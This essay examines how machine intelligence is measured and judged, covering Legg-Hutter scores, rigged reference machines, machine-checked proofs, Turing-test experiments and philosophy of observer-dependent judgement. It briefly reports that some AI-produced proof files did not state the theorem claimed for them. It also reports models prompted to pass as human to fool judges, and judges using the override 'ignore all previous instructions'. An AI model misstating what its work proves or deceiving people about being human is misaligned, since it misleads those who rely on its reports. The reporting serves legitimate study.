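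| Policy | Reward in Steady | Reward in Switch | Score if Steady has 2 bits and Switch 4 | Score if Steady has 4 bits and Switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always up | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Alternate | 0.667 | 1 | 0.229 | 0.292 |

Each policy behaves the same way and earns the same rewards on both machines, yet the ranking reverses. "Always up" ranks first only if Steady's program is at least two bits shorter than Switch's.

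Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They pointed out that this effect is limited, because any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with a translator, so program lengths change by no more than the translator's length. But even a 20-bit translator allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this. They calculated that over 99 per cent of the weight falls on environments with programs shorter than eight bits, so agents' scores depend heavily on which environments have these very short programs.

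### A machine on which doing nothing is brilliant

Hutter later helped show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used a slightly different version of the measure, in which every score lies between 0 and 1. They considered every weighting that gives each environment at least some weight.

The simplest example is a trap environment, where one first action brings the agent the full reward forever and the other brings none. If this environment has 0.999 of the weight, an agent that starts with the right action scores more than 0.999 and one that starts with the wrong action scores less than 0.001, so nothing else the agent does noticeably changes its score.

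They proved that for any policy a computer can follow, even "do nothing", one can choose a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible score. They also proved that the policy that scores highest on a given reference machine, which Hutter calls AIXI, scores almost 0 on some other machine where other policies score almost 1.

The favoured policy in the first result may not score close to 1, because the highest possible score on that machine may itself be low. Setting the trap so that the policy's first action is the right one can bring its score close to 1, but every other policy that starts in the same way then does just as well. Leike and Hutter used a more selective method, giving nearly all the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what the favoured policy would do, and gives no further reward once it does anything else.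 Following the policy is then the best choice whenever the agent can expect more than some tiny reward from doing so, say 0.001. The proof of the second result uses only AIXI's first action, so it works against any policy that always starts in the same way.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. If one policy beats another in some environment, there is always a different environment that rewards the second for doing what the first does not. Every comparison between agents therefore depends on how much weight each environment gets, since no agent has a lead that would survive every choice of weights.

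### Are some machines more natural?

Defenders of the measure can reply that nobody would choose a computer whose shortest programs punish every agent that acts. Leike and Hutter agree that their computers are unnatural, but say that researchers have not yet found a satisfactory account of which computers are natural.

Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine. This would exclude elaborate machines, but it requires a way of measuring a machine's complexity, and several simple machines may still give different intelligence scores.

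Markus Müller tried to identify the natural computers from the lengths of the translators between them. He considered a process that hops at random from one computer to another, with a hop more likely if the translator between the two is short. The most visited computers would have a claim to be the natural ones if each computer's share of the visits settled to a fixed value in the long run, but Müller found that the shares never settle.

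One could also accept only machines that need short translators to and from some ordinary computer. Leike and Hutter object that somebody must then choose the ordinary computer. The requirement may also exclude few machines. With a threshold of 0.001, their rigged machine needs a translator of at most 10 bits to run an ordinary computer's programs. Their limit on the length of the translator in the other direction grows with the length of the favoured policy's description, and "do nothing" has a very short description.

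A proposal by Legg and Joel Veness handles this example better. They chose weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. One way is to give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, which gives whatever reward the original does not. A policy that ignores what it receives gains in one exactly what it misses in the other, so it also scores 1/2. "Do nothing" could then never score close to 1, and the two policies in the table would tie, which seems right because neither learns anything. But this restriction on the weights doesn't determine how much finding food should count compared with playing chess. Legg and Hutter said that the chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. It would score higher on a reference machine with a short program for chess.

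An observer therefore chooses the reference machine, but has less freedom than Lagunez allowed. His observer can look at a robot, dislike it and adopt a criterion that it fails. Once people have agreed on a reference machine, they must apply the same weights to every agent, so a prejudice against robots can't affect the result. The danger is that somebody will choose the machine with a particular agent in mind.

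Someone must also decide what counts as reward. Legg and Hutter admit that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the environment, and that reward for particular agents is not part of the universe itself. In a board game, the rules determine who has won. For a bee, a researcher might choose to count nectar or offspring, much as Gershenson's observer chooses the goal behind σ. Ng explicitly treats the reward signal as the judge of how close the agent's behaviour comes to the best possible.

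Researchers also need some judgement to tell whether a measure works. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues report that early tests based on these ideas were useful for comparing systems of the same kind, but did not clearly show the huge difference between people and the AI programs of the time. They suggested that the test environments were unsuitable, rather than that the programs were nearly as intelligent as people, because human intelligence developed among other intelligent agents and the tests contained hardly any. This was a reasonable conclusion, but it relied on an opinion about people and programs that did not come from the tests. Early thermometers also had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, and people later trusted the thermometer when the two conflicted. People might come to trust a measure of intelligence in the same way, but its rankings would first have to stop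 depending on which reference machine somebody picked.

### A proof that passed the checkers

Some kinds of success in mathematics hardly depend on taste. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a paper and a computer-checkable proof, credited to an internal version of its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe turns, most lines through its centre move, but the axis stays where it is. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space similarly maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the trivial cases of the zero point and the whole space. Such a Hilbert space is an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, with lengths and angles, and a bounded linear operator is a rule that moves its points in a regular way and stretches distances by no more than a fixed factor.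 Claude constructed an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the two trivial ones.

The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself describes rebuilding the proof from scratch and running it through three checkers, all of which passed it. The auditors found no missing steps and no assumptions beyond three standard axioms. Someone convinced that machines can't reason would get the same result by running the same programs.

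A checker can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to check that it is the statement mathematicians cared about. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI didn't state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. For Claude's counterexample, the auditors traced every term back to its definition and confirmed that the statement was about Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class.

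The proof is therefore correct, and it answers the original question. But the checkers examined only the file, so their result doesn't show whether Claude acted intelligently in finding the proof. They would have passed the same file if Claude had copied it from an old journal, or if a program had found it by trying every possible string of symbols, shortest first.

Other evidence can rule out some of these possibilities. The blind search would take far too long, for much the same reason that Block's table would be far too big. Copying is a more realistic worry. According to Novaknown, the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers. A literature search can settle whether a proof is new without depending on anyone's opinion of machines.

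People who agree on all these facts may still apply different standards. By Legg and Hutter's measure, one theorem counts for almost nothing, and a machine that could prove only this one would score as low as Deep Blue. Gershenson could call the action intelligent because it achieved a goal, while Block would want to know how Claude arrived at the construction. Antipov's (2026) headline, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, sets the paper's five pages against a century of research, which suggests that a short solution to an old problem is especially impressive. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a more famous problem, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers passed it, and Novaknown reports that nobody can explain why it works. Both proofs are correct by the checkers' standard, but a mathematician who values insight may admire the five pages more, while one who cares most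 about the importance of the problem may prefer the Riemann proof.

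## Experiments on how judges decide

People who judge the same conversation or search through a maze may disagree, whereas a proof checker returns the same result whoever runs it. Experimenters can vary either what the judges see or who the judges are, while keeping the other fixed. They have mostly asked judges whether something was human, and less often whether it acted intelligently. A judge can answer the two questions differently, for example by identifying a machine because it shows more knowledge than a person would.

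### Choosing between a person and a program

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge typed to a person and a program in side-by-side windows and had about five minutes to say which was the person. The programs paused before replying, longer for longer messages. There were 1,023 games, and half had no more than eight messages.

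The programs were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and a version of ELIZA, the imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen gave all the language models a short prompt with instructions to convince the judge that they were human, and background such as recent news and the students' current courses. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama the *persona* of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models.

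The table shows how often judges picked each program as the human. A score of 50 per cent means that they picked the program as often as they picked the real person.

| Program | Student judges | Prolific judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
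| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 did much better than the people it played against when it had the persona, but scored half as much without it. Jones and Bergen argue that this doesn't undermine the pass, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and ELIZA's replies also come from rules that a person wrote. That is fair, but people still did part of the work of figuring out how to seem human. Bergen himself says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

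Whether a program passes also depends on the pass mark. At the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast, both models passed even without the persona, and ELIZA came within three points of passing with the Prolific judges. ELIZA turns "I am sad" into a question about sadness, so thought can't explain how close it came, and 30 per cent looks too low. Jones and Bergen used 50 per cent, but they didn't run the game between a man and a woman that Turing's own comparison requires.

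Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with 205 new judges from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of its games, Llama in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. The longer games had nearly three times as many messages, but this didn't help judges against the language models. GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5 had, but the judges and the length of the games were different, and Jones and Bergen hadn't chosen the persona with GPT-5 in mind.

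### What the judges asked about

Judges made small talk about the player's job or day in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of them. Only 12 per cent of the games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, like Turing's chess problem and addition sum.

Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for derailing language models, such as telling the player to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried either, and those who did may have been better judges. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that they can easily imitate someone who has had these experiences.

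When the judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the player's writing style (27 per cent) or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Many could say only that it felt right. A player's not knowing something was among the reasons most often associated with a correct verdict. Such a judge treats ignorance as a sign of a person, so a player can lose by being well informed. Turing had foreseen this for arithmetic, where his machine makes mistakes on purpose.

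One judge who chose ELIZA wrote that it was sarcastic, and another didn't think an AI would be so rude. They were used to polite chatbots, and ELIZA's habit of turning every remark back on the speaker didn't fit that pattern. Nothing suggests that they found it clever. Jones and Bergen conclude that judges compare each player with their own ideas of a person and of a machine. This explains how GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human, since real people don't always match other people's idea of a person. Jones and Bergen remark that the real people might have scored as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old.

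They argue that tricks of style alone can't explain the models' success, because a program that scores above 50 per cent has to seem more human than most of the people it meets. But if judges decide largely by style, a program that uses some slang and makes a few typos may well beat a person who writes carefully. The models also had to keep up a conversation about the judge's home town, which they couldn't do with tricks of style alone. The persona supplied the style, and its effect on GPT-4.5's score suggests how much the style contributed.

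Judges can quickly change what they treat as evidence of a machine. In 2023 the company AI21 Labs ran an online game in which players chatted and then guessed whether they had been talking to a person or a bot. Some people pretended to be bots by starting messages with phrases like "As an AI language model". Such phrases had once suggested a machine, but as players gained experience, they came to read them as signs of a person having fun. The verdict depended on the judge, but it wasn't arbitrary, because the experienced players had learnt who actually wrote such messages.

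### The same programs before different judges

Jones and Bergen's two groups of judges allow a rough comparison between the effects of the action and the judge. For GPT-4.5, adding the persona raised the score by 42 percentage points among students and 33 among Prolific users. Switching from student to Prolific judges raised it by only 6 points with the persona and 14 without. For Llama, the two effects were about equal. The persona raised the score by 18 or 19 points and the switch of judges raised it by 19 to 21, a gap between the two groups of judges that chance would rarely produce.

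Differences between the judges explain only part of the second effect. The students were playing against fellow students and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus, which made the human players easier to recognise. The prompts also differed slightly. Separating these causes would require showing both groups the same transcripts. Within each group, a judge's age, knowledge of language models or use of chatbots made no consistent difference to accuracy.

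If shared culture helps judges, a small language community should be difficult for a machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finland whose organisers recorded in advance that, for this reason, they expected judges to do better than chance. In 36 games, the final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges also gave verdicts during the conversations, 178 in all. They were undecided in 24 per cent of these but in only 8 per cent of the final ones, yet their accuracy barely improved. With so few games, the true rate of correct verdicts could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, so Finnish culture may have helped the judges a little.

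Expertise made more difference in an experiment by Mengmi Zhang, Elisa Pavarino and others, who gave 33 AI specialists the same tests as ordinary judges. The specialists were better at recognising machine-made answers and about equally good at recognising human ones. Turing kept experts off his jury, and one explanation is that he expected them to refuse to see intelligence in any machine. But if these specialists had simply been more suspicious, they would have rejected more human answers too. They seem to have noticed something the other judges missed, as one would expect if a verdict is evidence about who wrote the text.

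### Six tasks and two kinds of judge

The specialists were a small part of a much larger project. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected answers from 636 people and 37 programs and ran 72,191 tests on them, with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. The detailed figures here come from a 2025 version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*

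Three of the tasks used language: describing an image, answering one word with another, and holding a conversation. In the other three, which used vision, a person or a program named the main colour of an image, listed three things in it, or produced a path of eye movements across it. Half the answers came from people. A judge saw a single answer, or read a finished conversation, and said whether it came from a person or a machine.

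The last column of the table gives the human judges' distinguishing advantage, which is half the difference between the two percentages.

| Task | "Human" verdicts on human answers | "Human" verdicts on machine answers | Distinguishing advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 67% | 54% | 0.065 |
| Word association | 58% | 53% | 0.025 |
| Conversation | 66% | 53% | 0.065 |
| Main colour | 55% | 39% | 0.08 |
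| Three objects | 53% | 37% | 0.08 |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 0.065 |

Judges could hardly tell the difference in any of the tasks. This is unsurprising in the word task, since one word carries little information about who chose it. In the eye-movement task, many judges probably had no idea what normal eye movements look like. They did no better than chance when the researchers laid a path of eye movements over the wrong image, although they caught 82 per cent of fakes in which the eye stared at one random spot. Judges did not improve significantly when they were told after each practice answer whether they had been right.

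Most of the AI judges were simple classifiers. A language model turned each text into a list of numbers, and the classifier learnt from labelled examples to use these numbers to tell human texts from machine ones. For image descriptions, it correctly identified 72 per cent of the human answers and 83 per cent of the machine ones, an advantage of 0.275, without access to the image. For conversations, it received one sentence at a time while people read the whole exchange, but it still did better overall than they did.

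A judge may miss a machine because the text contains no trace of its origin, or because the judge misses the trace. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) proposes measuring these separately, as "encoding" and "readout". The classifier's success shows that the image descriptions did contain traces, which the human judges weren't using. The machine's descriptions were therefore indistinguishable from a human's only relative to those judges.

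The classifiers had trained on far more examples than any person had seen, so Zhang and colleagues retrained them on only as many as the human judges had received in the practice rounds. People then did better than the classifiers at image descriptions and colours, the classifiers still led in word association, objects and eye movements, and the two were about level on conversation. Much of the classifiers' original lead therefore came from their extra training examples. The classifiers also did worse against programs that were missing from their training.

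The two kinds of judge differed in accuracy and also in which programs they found hard to detect. Among the programs that held conversations, Meta's Blenderbot was the hardest for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. When two copies of Blenderbot talked to each other, people took them for human 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they did two real people (64 per cent). Which program counts as most like a human therefore depends on whether a person or a classifier is judging, even when both are given the same text. This may be partly because people follow a whole conversation, whereas the classifier used statistics within a sentence.

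All these judges could only read, not ask questions. Zhang and colleagues also ran a live version in which a judge questioned a person and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through a mobile app. The judges were right every time, even when the human players tried to pass for machines, as Turing had predicted. But the model had sometimes revealed itself by saying that it was an artificial intelligence program and couldn't answer. In 188 games using Llama 3 with its safeguards switched off, the judges made some mistakes, but fewer in longer conversations. These results are some evidence for Turing's decision to let the judge ask the questions, but they also show how much the earlier model's refusal to talk about politics had helped the judges.

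### Chatbots as judges of people

A general-purpose chatbot with no special training is a much weaker judge than a classifier. *Human or Machine?* (2026) asked nine AI models whether a spoken dialogue involved a machine. People were right 73 per cent of the time, the models averaged 45 per cent, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63 per cent. Several models called nearly every dialogue human, and another tended to answer "machine".

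Such habits make a simple count of successes hard to interpret. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. The count could be low because the AI participants imitated people well, or because the chatbots tended to answer "human" whoever they were judging. To distinguish these explanations, one would also need to know how often the chatbots recognised real people.

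In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and a number of language models talked in online rooms of four and then tried to name all the humans present. An answer was correct only if it named every human and nobody else, so a random guess had a one in eight chance of being right. The people did better than the models, although only half of those they named as human were. The models' messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, which was a large clue. Evidently, a model that converses well isn't necessarily a good judge of conversations. The nine language models that tried to recognise copies of themselves had shown the same difference between skill at imitating and skill at judging.

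### Rating the intelligence of a search

None of these judges had to say whether anything was intelligent, but the participants in *Plans or Outcomes* (Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) did. They watched agents search a maze for a hidden goal and rated how intelligent each agent was, which is very nearly Lagunez's arrangement.

The researchers wanted to know whether people judge intelligence by the result or by the quality of the decisions that led to it. The two can differ, as in this invented example. A searcher stands in a corridor. The doorway of a room with eight hidden squares is two steps to the left, and the doorway of a cupboard with two hidden squares is four steps to the right. The goal is equally likely to be on any of the ten squares, and anyone who reaches a doorway can see everything inside.

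A searcher who tries the room first finds the goal in 2 steps in eight cases out of ten. In the other two she needs 8 steps, because she has to walk back and then go to the cupboard. Her average is 3.2 steps. A searcher who tries the cupboard first needs 4 steps in two cases out of ten and 10 steps in the rest, an average of 8.8. This time the goal is in the cupboard.

| Searcher | First choice | Average steps to expect | Steps taken this time |
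|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Room | 3.2 | 8 |
| Ben | Cupboard | 8.8 | 4 |

An observer who judges by results will think Ben is more intelligent, and one who judges by planning will think Ann is. Kryven and colleagues defined both criteria mathematically, scoring the result by how well the agent had done when it reached the goal and the planning by how closely its moves matched those of an ideal planner.

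In three experiments, people judged intelligence by both planning and outcome. They could also rate the planning when they never saw whether the agent found the goal, so a judge can call an action intelligent without seeing it succeed. *Outcome or Strategy?*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, sorted people into two groups. One group rated good decisions highly even when bad luck led to a bad result. The other gave neutral ratings until it knew the result, then rated quick success highly, even if it was accidental. In *Attributed Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis with five experiments, Kryven (2018) found that most people judged by planning and a minority by results.

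People's choice of criterion was related to their own abilities. In the thesis, the worse someone was at planning a route, the more likely they were to judge by results. In the 2021 paper, the weight people gave each criterion was related to their capacity for cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer before giving it. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Kryven and colleagues think that people judge the plan when they have enough information and mental capacity, and otherwise fall back on the result. Another possible explanation is that people who reflect more took more care over the ratings.

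On this explanation, two observers who disagree about Ann and Ben may have the same idea of intelligence. One may be unable to work out which choice was better, and may be using the result as a clue. That favours the evidential view, since planning is then something that better judges detect more reliably. Gershenson could reply that the observer who prefers Ben is correctly applying a different criterion. Some people might still judge by results after seeing the calculation. An experiment could test this by showing observers the calculation and asking for new ratings. Those who changed their minds would have been applying the planning criterion badly before.

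The maze results also complicate Turing's claim that we see little intelligence in behaviour we can explain and predict. Good planners can predict what an ideal searcher will do, because they would do the same, yet they tend to rate its intelligence highly. But they predict its behaviour from its goal, as in Dennett's intentional stance, whereas Turing's observer has found out the rules that produce the behaviour. Nobody told Kryven's participants what rules their agents followed.

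### Explaining intelligence away

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop calling something intelligent once a machine can do it, or once people know how the machine does it. Turing described it in 1952 when he spoke of donkey-work, and Hofstadter's reaction to Deep Blue is a well-known case. *RogueAI* (2026) describes something similar today, remarking that language models routinely pass the imitation game in casual settings while few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. But the AI effect requires people to have changed their minds, and this remark is about researchers as a group, many of whom may never have accepted the test. Block, for example, rejected it in 1981, when no machine could pass.

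Jones and Bergen suggest that such a change has taken place among the public. In 1950 a judge might sensibly have tested for intelligence, since no machine had much of it. Computers now excel at logic and arithmetic, so people may think of social skill as the hardest thing for a machine to copy, which would explain why so few judges asked about chess or sums. This is a reasonable guess, though nobody has comparable games from the 1950s. It also concerns what distinguishes people from machines, which may differ from what people consider intelligent. For example, a judge may stop asking about arithmetic because calculators can do it, and still think that a child who is good at it is clever.

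In a more relevant experiment involving Google DeepMind, known as the moral Turing test, people agreed less with a moral judgement if they believed that a machine had written it. Agreement isn't the same as finding something intelligent, and the disagreement may have come before the belief. Someone who dislikes a moral judgement may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it.

Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning the explanation at random. They might show everyone the same search through a maze, tell a random half that the agent was following a short list of rules, and compare the two groups' ratings. If the informed group gave lower ratings, the explanation would have caused the difference, but that still might not be prejudice, since people are right to think less of Block's chess player once they hear that he copied his moves.

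A fairer test would include a person who works the same way as the machine, like the weak chess player in Turing's 1948 game. If a judge calls the person intelligent for searching through possible moves, but stops calling the machine intelligent on learning that it searches too, the method can't be the reason. Without this comparison, one can't tell how much of the AI effect is prejudice and how much is people discovering that a task needed less thought than they had assumed.

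### Seeing a mind in ELIZA

The opposite error, called the *ELIZA effect*, is to credit a simple program with understanding because its replies look as if someone had meant them. Block gave this as his reason for keeping judges out of the definition of intelligence. Judges took ELIZA for the human in 23 per cent of the five-minute games, which seems to support him.

ELIZA's score of 23 per cent may overstate how many judges it convinced. Some may have chosen it because the other player seemed less human, perhaps a student who typed three dull words and left. Others may have guessed. If 46 per cent of the judges had guessed at random and the rest had been right, ELIZA would have scored 23 per cent on average without convincing anybody. The judges who gave reasons weren't all guessing, but some of their reasons, such as ELIZA's rudeness, had little to do with understanding.

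Longer conversations didn't make ELIZA more convincing either. When Jones and Bergen made everyone continue for fifteen minutes, accuracy against ELIZA was 83 per cent, higher than in the five-minute games. Within the five-minute games, judges were less accurate about ELIZA the longer the game lasted, probably because they could stop early and those who recognised it at once did so.

Zhang and colleagues' judges favoured the answer "human" on some tasks but not on others. They gave it about 60 per cent of the time for image descriptions and conversations, but only 45 to 47 per cent of the time for objects and colours, when 50 per cent would have been right. The judges in the Loebner contest of January 2000 had leaned towards "machine". Proudfoot argues for pairing a human with a machine, which counters either bias.

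These tests can't measure the ELIZA effect in its original form, however. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program when she asked to be alone with it, so she would have correctly identified the machine in such a test.

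## Unobserved acts, disagreeing judges and circular definitions

Experimenters always supply a judge, but people and animals do many things that no one witnesses. Anyone who thinks a judge's verdict helps make an action intelligent has to account for those actions, and for actions on which two judges disagree. And if an action is intelligent only because judges call it so, it is unclear what a judge should look for.

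### A shelter that nobody sees

Suppose a castaway on an uninhabited island builds a shelter above the tide line, with its back to the wind and a roof sloped so that rain runs off. He dies a year later, a storm carries the shelter away, and nobody ever learns of it. Did he act intelligently? He may have admired his own work, and readers will have an opinion, but Lagunez asked for a third person, and there is none in the story.

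Taken literally, Gershenson's slogan that intelligent actions are the ones people judge to be intelligent implies that an act nobody observes is not intelligent. Similarly, if a football referee doesn't see the ball cross the line, the score stays the same, even if any referee with a better view would have given the goal.

The literal answer has odd results when a verdict comes late. If a historian saw a photograph of the shelter a century later and admired the castaway's work, the work would become intelligent only then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* reports a similar complaint about the view that scientists construct scientific facts, which seems to imply that people in the twentieth century brought about facts about dinosaur anatomy.

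Gershenson's *Contextuality* offers a milder answer. It separates *absolute being*, what a thing is independently of any observer, from *relative being*, what it is for someone. The castaway's roof kept the rain out whether or not anyone observed it, but there was nobody for whom it was intelligent. Gershenson treated mistakes in the same way, writing that an error arises when someone detects an inconsistency within a context. But if one of the roof beams was rotten and later broke, we would normally say that the castaway then discovered a mistake he had already made. Gershenson also wrote of potential errors that people have yet to find, so there can presumably be potential intelligence too, which a judge would have recognised.

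The second answer is that the castaway acted intelligently because a suitable judge would have said so. The response-dependence theory of colour can take the same form. According to *Response-Dependence Theories*, a thing is red if it *would* look red in normal conditions, so a tomato in a closed fridge is red.

This answer requires us to say which judge we mean. The shelter might have impressed a sailor but not an architect, so there is no single fact about what "an observer" would have said.

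The judge's presence might also change the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives the example of a red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room. The chameleon turns green when somebody turns on the light to see its colour, so it is red in the dark even though it would not look red in good light. Likewise, if an observer had landed on the island, the castaway would have dropped his tools and run to the boat.

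The philosopher Crispin Wright avoids the problem by moving the normal conditions to the front:

If conditions are normal, then (x is red if and only if the observer judges that x is red).

The chameleon in the dark doesn't make this formula false, because the formula implies nothing about that case. Hossein Khani's *Intention and Judgment-Dependence* confirms that Wright's account implies nothing about cases where the conditions don't hold. But then it implies nothing about the castaway either, and the reason for asking what a judge would have said was to get an answer about him.

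We could instead imagine a judge who can't disturb anything. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne discusses the view that someone has a belief if and only if an ideal interpreter would attribute it to them. Byrne imagines this interpreter as an invisible onlooker who can also study film from hidden cameras, has unlimited concentration and never misapplies the rules people use to interpret one another. But as we improve the judge, her contribution becomes less clear. If the position of the shelter and the way he built it guarantee her verdict, we could list those features and leave her out. Byrne says that a theory that could do without its interpreter isn't a version of interpretivism.

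The third answer is that he acted intelligently whether or not anybody would have said so. Archaeologists talk this way when they admire a stone tool, since they think they have discovered its maker's skill rather than conferred it. In the same way, a definite number of fish swam past the island that year, even though nobody knows what it was.

Those who give this answer must say what made the action intelligent. The castaway wanted to stay dry, which gives the action a goal that no observer had to choose. But that goal doesn't settle how well he had to succeed, or whether luck counts. Block would ask how he arrived at the design. On Legg and Hutter's measure, one shelter would count for almost nothing. These disagreements would be no easier to settle if someone had watched him build it.

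### Two judges and one shelter

Now suppose a camera recorded everything. The castaway spent his first two days on the shelter and only then looked for water. Clara watches the film and says this was intelligent, and Tom says it wasn't. Kryven's participants disagreed in a similar way about searches of a maze. Philosophers have studied such disputes mostly in matters of taste and morals, and they disagree about what the two people mean.

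| Reading | What Clara and Tom assert | Do they contradict each other? | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism | Clara is impressed; Tom isn't | No | Yes |
| Contextualism | It was intelligent by Clara's standard; it wasn't by Tom's | No | Yes |
| Truth-relativism | It was intelligent; it wasn't | Yes | Yes, each as assessed by their own standard |
| Invariantism | It was intelligent; it wasn't | Yes | No |

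Subjectivism is the easiest to test. Suppose Tom learns that a freezing storm arrived on the third night and that the castaway had seen it coming. He may well take back "That wasn't intelligent", but he has no reason to take back "I wasn't impressed", which was true when he said it. So his judgement about intelligence was more than a report of his reaction.

For a contextualist, "intelligent" is a little like "nearby", which needs a place to be near. Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, compares the general idea to discoveries in physics that a property involves more terms than people had thought. This reading is the closest to Gershenson's. He said that philosophers who argue about whether the mind is only in the brain have different concepts of mind, and that the problem "just evaporates" once they understand each other. Clara and Tom's argument might evaporate too, if she was thinking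 about staying dry and he was thinking about staying alive. But if they know each other's standards and go on arguing, a contextualist can't easily say what they are arguing about, because Tom's "No" doesn't deny anything Clara said.

Truth-relativists try to explain how Clara and Tom can contradict each other without either being at fault. On their view, Clara asserts what Tom denies, but whether it is true depends on who is assessing it. The linguist Peter Lasersohn proposed that the truth of a sentence about taste depends on a judge as well as on a time and a possible state of the world. We usually take ourselves as the judge, but we can adopt someone else's position, as a parent does when calling a fairground ride fun despite hating it.

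The result is *faultless disagreement*, which *Relativism about Truth Itself* (Wright, 2008) describes as disagreement about a shared content in which neither side need have gone wrong over evidence or procedure. A short argument seems to show that this is impossible. If the castaway's action was intelligent, Tom believes something untrue and is therefore mistaken, and if it wasn't, Clara is. The philosopher Max Kölbel avoids this conclusion by counting a belief as a mistake only if it is untrue *from the believer's own perspective*. Critics answer that if both can be right, it isn't clear in what sense they still disagree.

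Invariantists say that the standard is the same for everyone, so at least one of the two judges is wrong. An invariantist can still hold that judges play a part in making things intelligent. Byrne points out that if an ideal judge's verdict matches the facts as a matter of meaning, anyone who disagrees with that judge is mistaken.

Clara and Tom can apply different readings to different parts of their argument. They can start by saying what they think the castaway was trying to do, which may settle it. If they both mean survival, they can work out whether two days without water was more dangerous than two nights without shelter, and one of them may have misjudged the risk. If they agree about all of this, Tom may still think the plan was too obvious to be called intelligent. Truth-relativism is most plausible for this remaining disagreement, which may be small.

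### When everybody agrees

Gershenson knew that people would accuse him of allowing any verdict. He replied in *Contextuality* that people learn most of their contexts from one another and live in the same universe, so their experiences and contexts are similar. He called his position a "contextual relativism grounded on experience". In *On the Notion of Cognition*, he added that people check the contexts they agree on against a shared world, and concluded that there was no danger of radical relativism.

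This helps to explain why people agree, for example why so few call rocks clever, but it doesn't explain why they are right. It should therefore be tested on a community that agrees and seems to be wrong. In an imaginary village, everyone believes that only people who speak can think. A deaf woman who uses sign language works out which valve in the village pump has failed, then repairs the pump. The villagers all say that she has a knack for pumps and that no intelligence was involved.

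The villagers agree for the reasons Gershenson described. They learnt their idea of intelligence from one another, and they have all used the same pump. A villager who expected the pump to stay broken would learn from experience that this was wrong, but the villagers don't learn to use "intelligent" differently, because they can attribute every successful repair to the knack.

Gershenson could say that the villagers' context is too narrow, since he preferred contexts that contain many others. But he also allowed a wide context to contain contradictions. In one that included both the villagers' view and ours, the answer would be "yes and no". He concluded that no context is completely right or wrong and that we should tolerate other people's, but this tolerance wouldn't help the woman much.

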